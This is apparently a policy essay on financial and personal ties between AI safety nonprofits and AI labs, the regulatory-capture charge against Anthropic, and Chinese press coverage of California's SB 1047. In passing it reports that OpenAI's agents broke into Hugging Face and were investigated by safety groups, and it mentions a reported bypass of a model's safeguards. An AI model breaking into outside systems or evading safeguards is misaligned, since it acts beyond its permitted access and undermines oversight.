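Safety groups usually asked for stricter rules than the labs wanted, but a group can oppose a company over a bill and still depend on it. A lab might give the group money or free use of its models. The group's donors might own shares in a lab and so gain when the lab does, even if the lab never asks them for anything. The group's staff may have come from a lab or hope to work for one. Other ties are personal or intellectual, such as a marriage or a shared philosophy. These give nobody a financial motive, but they tend to make people slower to suspect each other.

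### Who pays for the groups?

The Center for AI Safety has taken money from OpenAI's nonprofit. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a funding profile drawn from tax filings, lists a $333,333 grant in 2024 for safety research. That was under 3 percent of the $13 million in funding that Grantable found for 2023 and 2024, so losing it would not have hurt the center much. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm also sponsored SB 1047 despite OpenAI's opposition. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page from another grant database, lists the center as a recipient again in 2025.

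About 70 percent of the $13 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $2.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from many donors, so the profile does not show whose money it was.

The bill's sponsor was the separate Action Fund, whose finances are much harder to trace. Cause IQ lists the fund's revenue for 2023, the year before the bill, as $718,870, all from contributions. American law lets lobbying nonprofits of this kind keep their donors' names private. Someone with a stake in a lab could therefore have helped pay for the campaign, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

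The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety since 2023. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore, he takes a $1 salary and holds no shares. This removes the usual financial motive but leaves a personal link to Musk, the only owner of a frontier lab who openly backed SB 1047. Hendrycks could have influenced Musk as easily as Musk could have influenced him.

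METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do and whether their developers might lose control of them, has the strictest published rule on money. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier lab employees. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all from contributions and none from fees for services.

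METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and lab staff supplied less than half of its funding. Barnes had left OpenAI after signing an agreement not to disparage the company. In a later comment, she said that legal advice suggested the agreement was probably unenforceable, and that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest.

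METR still depends on the labs for access to their models and for large amounts of free computing. A lab that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR discloses this dependence, but no rule about donations can remove it, because an organisation can't test models without access to them.

### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the largest known donors to the Center for AI Safety, have also owned part of Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's page on Moskovitz, a secondary source, says they moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. They presumably can't keep any further gains, but if the vehicle still holds the shares, a rise in Anthropic's value would give them more to donate.

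This incentive is real but fairly weak. If a new law made Anthropic worth 1 percent more, a $500 million stake would gain $5 million. Even if the stake has since grown tenfold, it would gain only $50 million. The couple do most of their giving through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and expects to give away $2 billion in 2026.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that it serves Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient and may route much of their giving through it.

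Two other early investors link Anthropic to the safety movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried funded work on AI risk, invested $500 million. FTX later collapsed, and that tie ended in 2024 when its stake was sold for $884 million to help repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). Tallinn's investment doesn't show that the institute works for Anthropic, and in its 2023 letter the institute asked for a halt that Amodei did not endorse.

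A much larger tie may still be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, a pledge that Fortune (2026) also reports. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $38 billion in all when investors valued the company at $380 billion. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, the same shareholdings would make them worth about $97 billion. Many other employees have pledged smaller shares of their income. Nothing compels any of them to pay, and much of the money may go to global health, but even a small fraction would be a lot for AI safety groups. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.)

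After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in METR and Redwood Research, a safety group that had received $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if future grants come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a fall in AI stocks would cut the budget for checking the labs just when they might be tempted to take more risks. The argument is sound for future grants, but Redwood's existing grant came from a foundation funded mostly with Facebook money.

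Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. METR refuses such donations. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on accepting them.

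### One movement, several employers

Karnofsky has ties to both the labs and the safety groups. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI in its early years. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it expected the partnership to help reduce the risks of advanced AI and to put it in a better position to promote its own ideas in the field. Here the donor was trying to influence the lab, whereas a capture reading usually assumes that the labs recruited the movement to serve their business.

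The overlap is still strongest at Anthropic. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky wrote that many of the company's staff are socially part of the AI safety community. Transformer warns of groupthink, because the people who monitor Anthropic often share its staff's worldview. They might judge its mistakes more kindly than Meta's even if they receive no money from it.

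| Group | On record | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Grants from OpenAI's nonprofit and Good Ventures; director advises xAI | — | The Action Fund's donors |
| METR | Free use of labs' models; founder came from OpenAI; refuses money from labs and their staff | — | The value of the free use |
| Future of Life Institute | Co-founder invested in Anthropic | — | Whether he still holds the shares |
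| Encode | Sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 | OpenAI suspected that Musk funded it; Encode denies this | Its main donors |
| Secure AI Project | Sponsored SB 53 | — | Its main donors |
| PauseAI | Campaigns against all the labs | Its American branch says Coefficient refused it money to help Anthropic | Its main donors |

"Unknown" here means that none of the works cited gives the answer. The groups may have disclosed it elsewhere.

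### The American charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing".

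Sacks was wrong that Anthropic was principally responsible for the push for state AI regulation. Nonprofits sponsored California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. Anthropic also took no official position on New York's RAISE Act at first.

In a statement that month, Dario Amodei pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

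Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading labs and help their smaller competitors. Sacks then wrote on X that an AI regulator would be like the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sides mostly with Amodei. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they all have to follow food safety rules that large chains probably find easier to meet. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but competing with the leading AI labs can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant.

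The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for its generic competitors. Miller says that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford independent testing. But Amodei wanted only the most capable models tested, and a ten-person start-up is unlikely to train one. Miller is more persuasive about the start-up's suppliers, because the start-up might have to pay Anthropic if testing kept a free model off the market.

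Amodei's reply about small companies also leaves out the competitors that worry Anthropic most. In the July statement denying that Anthropic wanted a ban on open-weight models, he said a ban would protect American companies from competition without stopping criminals. But he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back Chinese developers. One of them, Moonshot AI, had just released an open-weight model that came close to American performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Exempting American start-ups doesn't address the suspicion that Anthropic wants protection from Chinese competitors. Amodei defends the measures on national security grounds and says he has held these views for years. He could have both commercial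 and security motives, and OpenAI and Google would benefit from the same measures.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* makes the subtler charge that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety mission and that the mission always happens to suit its business. Its best example is the release of Fable 5, when Anthropic said it would secretly make the model less useful to anyone building a rival frontier model, which it expected to affect about 0.03 percent of use. Anthropic justified this on safety grounds, saying that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it dropped the secrecy and openly passed such requests to an older model.

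This restriction is better evidence that Anthropic uses safety for commercial ends than anything the company asked of a legislature. It affected competitors directly, and Anthropic alone decided what counted as a danger. It was not regulatory capture, because no regulator was involved. But whenever Anthropic gives a safety reason for something that hurts a rival, it is reasonable to ask whether a less harmful measure would have worked. In this case one did, at least as far as the secrecy was concerned.

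### A weaker promise and some real costs

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier pledge not to train a model unless the company could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A company trying to turn safety into a barrier for others would normally want to keep its own high standards, since they make a strict law easier for it to obey. After February, a law imposing the old pledge on every lab would have been harder for Anthropic to obey than before. The change therefore fits the entry-barrier theory badly. A simpler commercial explanation fits quite well, because Anthropic gave up the promise most likely to slow it down in the same month that it raised $30 billion from investors.

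Kaplan's explanation also supports rules that bind every lab, and the change weakens any claim that Anthropic's good intentions can replace a law.

Some of Anthropic's positions have worked against its commercial interests. It said that its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons would cost it billions. Its warnings may also have contributed to the export order that briefly closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* count in which 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics said this talk helped cause the order. The count doesn't prove that, and a reported way around the model's safeguards was a more immediate cause.

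Amodei also says that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, but he doesn't say how much. The refusal also benefits Anthropic by keeping its models away from potential competitors.

The company's revenue grew several times over in 2026 despite these costs, but the costs still count against Stratechery's claim that every policy turns out to be good for business. A company that cared only about revenue could have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as OpenAI more or less did.

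### Do the groups oppose Anthropic?

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, attacked Anthropic within days of the policy change. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* credits the company for refusing the Pentagon but calls this the bare minimum. It says Anthropic kept its two military restrictions but abandoned its safety pledge, the commitment that might actually have slowed the race. It concludes that if the lab with the strongest voluntary commitments could not keep them, no lab could, and it calls for national laws and a global treaty.

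PauseAI is unlikely to be a front organisation, because the halt it calls for would stop Anthropic from training the models it plans to sell. Its position also seems to have cost it funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient did not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is an accusation from a disappointed applicant, however. Coefficient might have turned her down because it disagreed with her methods or thought a pause unrealistic, and Transformer reports no evidence that Anthropic took part in the decision.

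The other groups have shown their independence less dramatically. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047 in a form that Anthropic would not support. The Future of Life Institute wanted compulsory outside audits while Anthropic was asking the state to let developers write their own safety plans. In 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a power to stop AI research, while Anthropic endorsed a letter about pacing it. Some people in the movement think Anthropic should never have existed, because its founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then added another competitor to the AI race.

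There is little evidence on whether the Secure AI Project is independent of the labs. It appears in the record mainly as a sponsor of SB 53, which Anthropic supported. That is consistent with an independent group whose bill Anthropic liked, but also with a group close to Anthropic. Knowing its donors, or finding a case in which it asked for something Anthropic opposed, would help distinguish the two.

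METR's record is different because it investigates labs and doesn't usually campaign. Its work on the Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI had invited METR in. A damaging report that a lab had tried to prevent would be stronger evidence of independence.

The Anthropic Institute (called the Anthropic Research Institute in the Fudan analysis of the pause) should not count as independent support for Anthropic, because it is part of the company, which funds it and sets its agenda. Its research may be good, but its agreement with Anthropic is not evidence of what outside groups think.

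The other is Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It is a separate nonprofit with three political action committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives its total as of June 2026. Anthropic's gift of $20 million would be a quarter of that. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) quotes the company's reason for giving, that "vast resources" had gone to the other side. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, had by then raised over $125 million. Anthropic's reason may be true, but a group that gets a quarter of its money from one lab can't vouch for its own independence from that lab.

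### Beliefs that came before the shares

Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In those years, Anthropic's future founders and many future staff of safety groups took their ideas from the same small movement, so their shared belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe needs no commercial explanation. That belief can also explain why both Anthropic and Encode wanted SB 53.

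The split over SB 1047 and the anger at the new scaling policy are harder to explain by a shared interest in Anthropic's profits. In both cases, groups with the same intellectual origins as the company asked for something that would have cost it money or limited its freedom.

Donors still have influence despite these shared origins. Coefficient can decide whether a sincere group has five employees or fifty. If moderate groups are well funded and PauseAI is not, the movement as a whole will sound closer to Anthropic, even if nobody changes their mind. Anthropic's employees may soon have far more money to give than Coefficient does. If the groups that accept their money become less critical of Anthropic than those that refuse it, the commercial explanation will deserve much more weight than it does now.

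## Did Chinese coverage show the SB 1047 split, and why might later readings omit it?

In August 2024, Chinese newspaper readers could learn that the largest American AI companies were fighting SB 1047. On 27 August, the day before the California Assembly voted, the Chinese-language *Global Times* published Zhuo Ran and Wang Yi's *加州AI法案让硅谷陷入“分裂”* (2024) ("California AI Bill 'Splits' Silicon Valley"), whose full headline includes the words "technology giants openly oppose".

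Zhuo and Wang wrote that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had jointly proposed the bill. They quoted its adviser Calvin, who said the August amendments helped clarify that the bill was about testing for and reducing risks. He was apparently the Nathan Calvin whom OpenAI subpoenaed a year later, when he worked for Encode. Zhuo and Wang also reported that Dan Hendrycks expected the bill to make large technology companies find and remove dangers in their expensive products. They described Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as supporters, and Anthropic as a start-up that had asked for changes and then gave the bill cautious approval.

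The opponents got nearly twice as much space as the supporters, and Fei-Fei Li got the most of anyone. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the bill threatened California's position as a leader in AI and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Meta said the bill would stop companies from releasing open-source models. Near the end, Zhuo and Wang wrote that legislators had changed the bill a great deal but still not persuaded Silicon Valley's most important labs that it was worth passing.

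The imbalance favoured the critics, but it also made the labs' opposition obvious. Readers learned less about the bill's sponsors. Zhuo and Wang gave the Action Fund a garbled Chinese name, roughly "AI Safety Action Fund Center", and did not explain that it was the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's nonprofit. They did not mention the other two sponsors or the unions. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes a press release from the sponsors that lists a much wider coalition by the end of September, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists.

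### From the veto to the audit laws

Xinhua, the state news agency, also reported the split, though for foreign readers. *California governor vetoes controversial AI bill* (2024) listed safety groups, unions, some entrepreneurs and Hollywood stars as supporters, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and members of Congress as opponents. It also quoted two of the bill's three sponsors. The Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed "the enduring power and influence of the deep-pocketed tech industry".

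Olle was accusing the industry of capture that weakens regulation. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, thus reported that charge about SB 1047 two years before the Fudan analyses accused Anthropic of seeking an entry barrier. Xinhua left out Anthropic's and Elon Musk's cautious support for the bill, which Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) included. This omission made AI companies look more united against the bill than they were.

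A third text from 2024 covered the argument about small competitors but not the split. On 10 August, Fortune China published a translation of Fei-Fei Li's article against the bill. She argued that it would hurt the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She wrote that university models were below the bill's thresholds but would cross them if the United States invested more in academic AI. She named only Scott Wiener as being behind the bill and did not discuss the large companies' views on it. OpenAI had not yet come out against the bill.

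Fei-Fei Li described the bill as one that would hurt everyone except the giants. Someone who read only her article could easily have assumed that the giants wanted it, though she did not claim this. Yao and Guo raised a similar worry about university laboratories in 2026, but there is no sign that they took it from her.

By September 2026, news reports had also stopped mentioning the safety groups. Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing that month. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits AB 1405 covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), again in English, reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills and that OpenAI supported them. It did not mention Anthropic, which had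 also supported them, or any safety group. It recalled that Newsom had vetoed "a broader frontier AI bill" in 2024 and gave his reasons, but did not say who had supported or opposed that bill.

ifeng carried a short IT Home report on the same laws, *加利福尼亚州颁布美国首份人工智能安全保障法案* (2026), which told Chinese readers even less. It quoted only Newsom and named no company or campaigner. Its headline called the laws America's first AI safety legislation, although Newsom had signed SB 53 a year earlier.

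| Report | Readers | Companies and their positions | Safety groups | Most space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune China, August 2024 | Chinese | None named | None | Fei-Fei Li |
| *Global Times*, August 2024 | Chinese | OpenAI and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously for | Action Fund; Hendrycks | Opponents, especially Fei-Fei Li |
| Xinhua, September 2024 | Foreign | Google, Meta and OpenAI against | Action Fund, and such groups in general | Newsom, then both sides |
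| Xinhua, September 2026 | Foreign | OpenAI for | None | Contents of the laws |
| IT Home, September 2026 | Chinese | None named | None | Newsom |

Five reports are too few to generalize about the Chinese press, and none of them is about SB 53. But a large state-run newspaper did report the split in Chinese before the vote. As far as these reports show, the writers who left it out in 2026 were not banned from discussing it.

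Part of the omission may also simply reflect a change of subject. The 2024 texts covered a bill, and a reporter covering a bill has to say who supports and opposes it. The 2026 commentaries were about Anthropic, its share listing and its dispute over open models, so they had less reason to discuss a failed California bill. The two 2026 news reports also left out the safety groups, although neither made a capture argument, so the omission need not be an attempt to make the labs look guilty.

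### Borrowed sources

Chinese commentators took much of their case from David Sacks, Andrew Ng and other American critics, whom they quoted openly. This borrowing may explain why later readings omit the SB 1047 split, but that is conjecture.

Reliance on foreign sources can't explain the omission alone, because the 2024 reports relied on them too. Zhuo and Wang drew on Agence France-Presse, *Business Insider* and the *New York Times*, and they distinguished AI labs from independent safety groups because those sources did. By 2026 the sources had changed, and Yao and Guo learned about SB 53 from an essay by Dario Amodei, who had no reason to dwell on what others had done for the bill.

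Some American opponents of SB 1047 blamed the campaigners alone rather than grouping them with the labs. In the summer of 2024, Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* attacked the bill as a cause of effective altruists. On the other side, Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, said it was unsurprising that technology companies and investors wanted to avoid regulation, "but we should not confuse their interests with the public's interest." Semafor printed this in *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill*, next to a reply from Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who said the public outcry against the bill was massive.

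A Chinese writer who wanted to distinguish labs from safety groups could therefore have found the distinction in English-language sources, from both supporters and opponents of the bill. The writer may have found Sacks and Ng more useful because they were attacking the company, or the kind of company, the writer had already decided to discuss.

### An unfamiliar kind of organisation

China has few organisations like the Action Fund or Encode. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the American podcast Cognitive Revolution, which Anthropic sponsors, host Nathan Labenz describes a two-week visit in July 2026. He says that a few people with an unpopular idea in the United States can persuade one rich donor to support them for a decade. He found no such nonprofit sector for AI safety in China, where university staff do the comparable research. One professor who had published extensively on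 AI safety told him that colleagues did not discuss their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and called *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about runaway AI, "too political".

Labenz did not name the people he met, so nobody can check the conversations. There is better evidence for the institutional difference. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups inside the industry ministry. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues say that academics are among the main sources of policy ideas in China and often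 advise senior leaders.

The word "nonprofit" does little to show that the Center for AI Safety is independent of the labs. The Beijing Academy is also a nonprofit, but the state backs it and it has trained its own large models. A reader used to such bodies might reasonably ask which ministry, university or company backed the Center, and might guess that a lab did. This is a conjecture about readers' habits, and none of the Chinese commentaries offers evidence for it.

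There is also evidence against it, since Chinese specialists know several of the American groups well. According to Cognitive Revolution, researchers at the launch of an AI safety centre at Tsinghua showed slides with the logos of METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Palisade Research, whose earlier work had inspired them. One large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads the American safety debate every day and writes a report on it.

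However, these people know METR for its research, which would not necessarily teach them who sponsors bills in Sacramento. Unfamiliarity could explain the omission by a business columnist on Huxiu, but it is a weaker explanation for Yao and colleagues, who study AI governance and named the Future of Life Institute themselves.

### Visibility

Anthropic is much easier to notice than the groups. When SB 53 became law, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) accurately reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. This gave anyone summarising the story one company to remember, while few people outside California had heard of the bill's three sponsors.

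Chinese outlets also follow some Westerners more closely than others. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) reported that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with Sam Altman, Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Altman runs a lab, the other two are famous academics, and none of them became known as the head of a campaign group.

Anthropic also matters to Chinese readers for practical reasons. Unlike Encode, it refuses to serve companies under Chinese control, accuses Chinese developers of distillation, and sells models that Chinese programmers want to use.

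The difference in visibility is well documented, and it probably best explains why articles about Anthropic's shares or prices don't mention the SB 1047 split. Its effect on any particular author is still a guess. Yao and Guo have less of an excuse than the others, because their argument relied on three state laws.

### Do labs and advocates look alike on chips?

A Chinese writer might also leave out the dispute over SB 1047 because it seems unimportant from Beijing. Suppose a Chinese lab needs 100,000 advanced chips to train its next model, and American export controls let it buy only 20,000. The lab has to train a smaller model, wait, or use poorer chips. Compared with that, a yearly audit under Californian law would be a small burden. If American labs and safety groups both want the controls, their disagreement about the audit matters little to the Chinese lab.

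Amodei has done a lot to support this argument by calling for both a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China in the same essay. To a Chinese official, that can easily look like a proposal to stop the race while America is ahead. Amodei could reply that a lead gives American labs room to be careful, but that depends on trusting them to use it that way.

OpenAI has taken a similar position. In March 2025 it proposed export rules to the White House that would have given friendly countries access to American AI and denied it to China. She Zongming also reported that OpenAI was lobbying against Chinese open models.

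Among the safety groups, the closest match is Hendrycks, whose organisation sponsored SB 1047. In a strategy paper that same month, written with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he compared controlling advanced chips to controlling nuclear material. His organisation had fought OpenAI over the state bill in 2024, and within a year he was asking Washington for something that overlapped with what OpenAI wanted. Their reasons differed, since the paper's main aim was to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, which China might also want, but that difference would matter little to a Chinese company that could not buy chips.

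Nvidia, one of the largest of "the giants", is a counterexample to the claim that they have a single interest in holding China back. It makes the chips and is trying to sell them to China, so export controls reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025.

The safety groups have also sought Chinese support more openly than one would expect from the labs' lobbying. PauseAI's proposed global treaty, for example, could hardly work without China. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety and, as Bit Wise reports, drafted a joint statement on red lines for AI.

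| Actor | Chip sales to China | Working with China on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants tighter limits | Wants well-resourced labs in several countries to be able to pause together |
| OpenAI | Wanted China shut out in 2025 | Endorsed Pacing the Frontier |
| Nvidia | Calls the controls a failure | — |
| Center for AI Safety | Its director wants close control of chips | Chinese professors signed its statement |
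| Future of Life Institute | — | Its pause letter was open to Chinese scientists |
| Encode | — | Helped to organise Pacing the Frontier |
| PauseAI | — | Wants a global treaty |

A dash means that none of the works cited here gives a position. Some of these groups may well favour chip controls, and they have a reason to that is unrelated to sales. A treaty on AI would need something governments can count, and they can count advanced chips because these are physical objects that few companies can make.

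The single-interest reading is therefore more accurate on chips than on domestic regulation, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both compete with Chinese labs and wanted to limit what China could obtain. But they took different positions on SB 1047, and the advocates opposed OpenAI outright on that bill. The reading is still weak for the safety groups, because only one of the four in the table has a known position on chips and all four have some record of seeking agreement across borders.

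The two labs' shared interest on chips also differs from the interest described in most capture readings. A chip ban protects American labs from Chinese competitors but doesn't hurt American start-ups. Chinese ministries complained about this kind of protection in September 2026. Their complaint is reasonable as a criticism of foreign policy, but it doesn't support the claim that SB 1047 or SB 53 was meant to crush small developers in California.

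The argument about chips remains a conjectural explanation for the omission. Yao and Guo discuss chip controls, as does She Zongming, but they attribute the controls to Anthropic and don't claim that a safety group also wanted them. If agreement on chips were the reason for treating labs and campaigners as one, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

Not all Chinese experts think the controls matter that much. At a panel in Beijing in spring 2024, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, called the shortage of computing power a relatively short-term problem, and Bit Wise reports that the speakers worried more about talent. Models have grown since then, and the speakers might answer differently now.

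### Chinese experts who share the concern

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also spoke at that panel and wanted much of what Amodei would ask for two years later. He said that any AI model released in future should have to pass a safety certification. He had heard that 95 percent of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment went into safety. He thought AI companies should perhaps spend 10 or 15 percent of their research and development budgets on it, because their technology might also lead to human extinction.

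Zhang Hongjiang had nothing obvious to gain from protecting Anthropic. She Zongming later objected to compulsory testing, so Chinese opinion on it is evidently divided, and nationality does not determine a person's view.

At the same event, Li Hang explained the labs' choices by their commercial interests, without accusing anyone of bad faith. He said the best company will never open its models, while the third or fourth might do so to gain an advantage. He listed OpenAI and Anthropic as closed and Meta and Amazon as open. This is a good explanation that applies the same rule to every company, and Li did not use it to dismiss the danger.

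Singer and colleagues write that the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". They say the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, helped make catastrophic risk a respectable topic for Chinese policymakers by inviting senior Chinese scientists to sign its statement. The government's motives were more mixed, and Singer and colleagues think it supported the association largely to gain a place in international discussions.

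The same questions about motives apply to these experts as to Western ones. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who has warned about unreliable AI for years, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. Some experts may talk about safety to look like members of a global elite. But most of the statements the essay collects were made in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they would work poorly as propaganda aimed at foreigners.

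These experts can take the danger seriously without trusting American campaigners, and few have said what they think of them. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, a former president of the Beijing Academy, is the clearest exception. He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter, and in mid-2025 he claimed the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. The essay rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But Huang could have believed it only if he thought the campaigners were working against OpenAI's plans.
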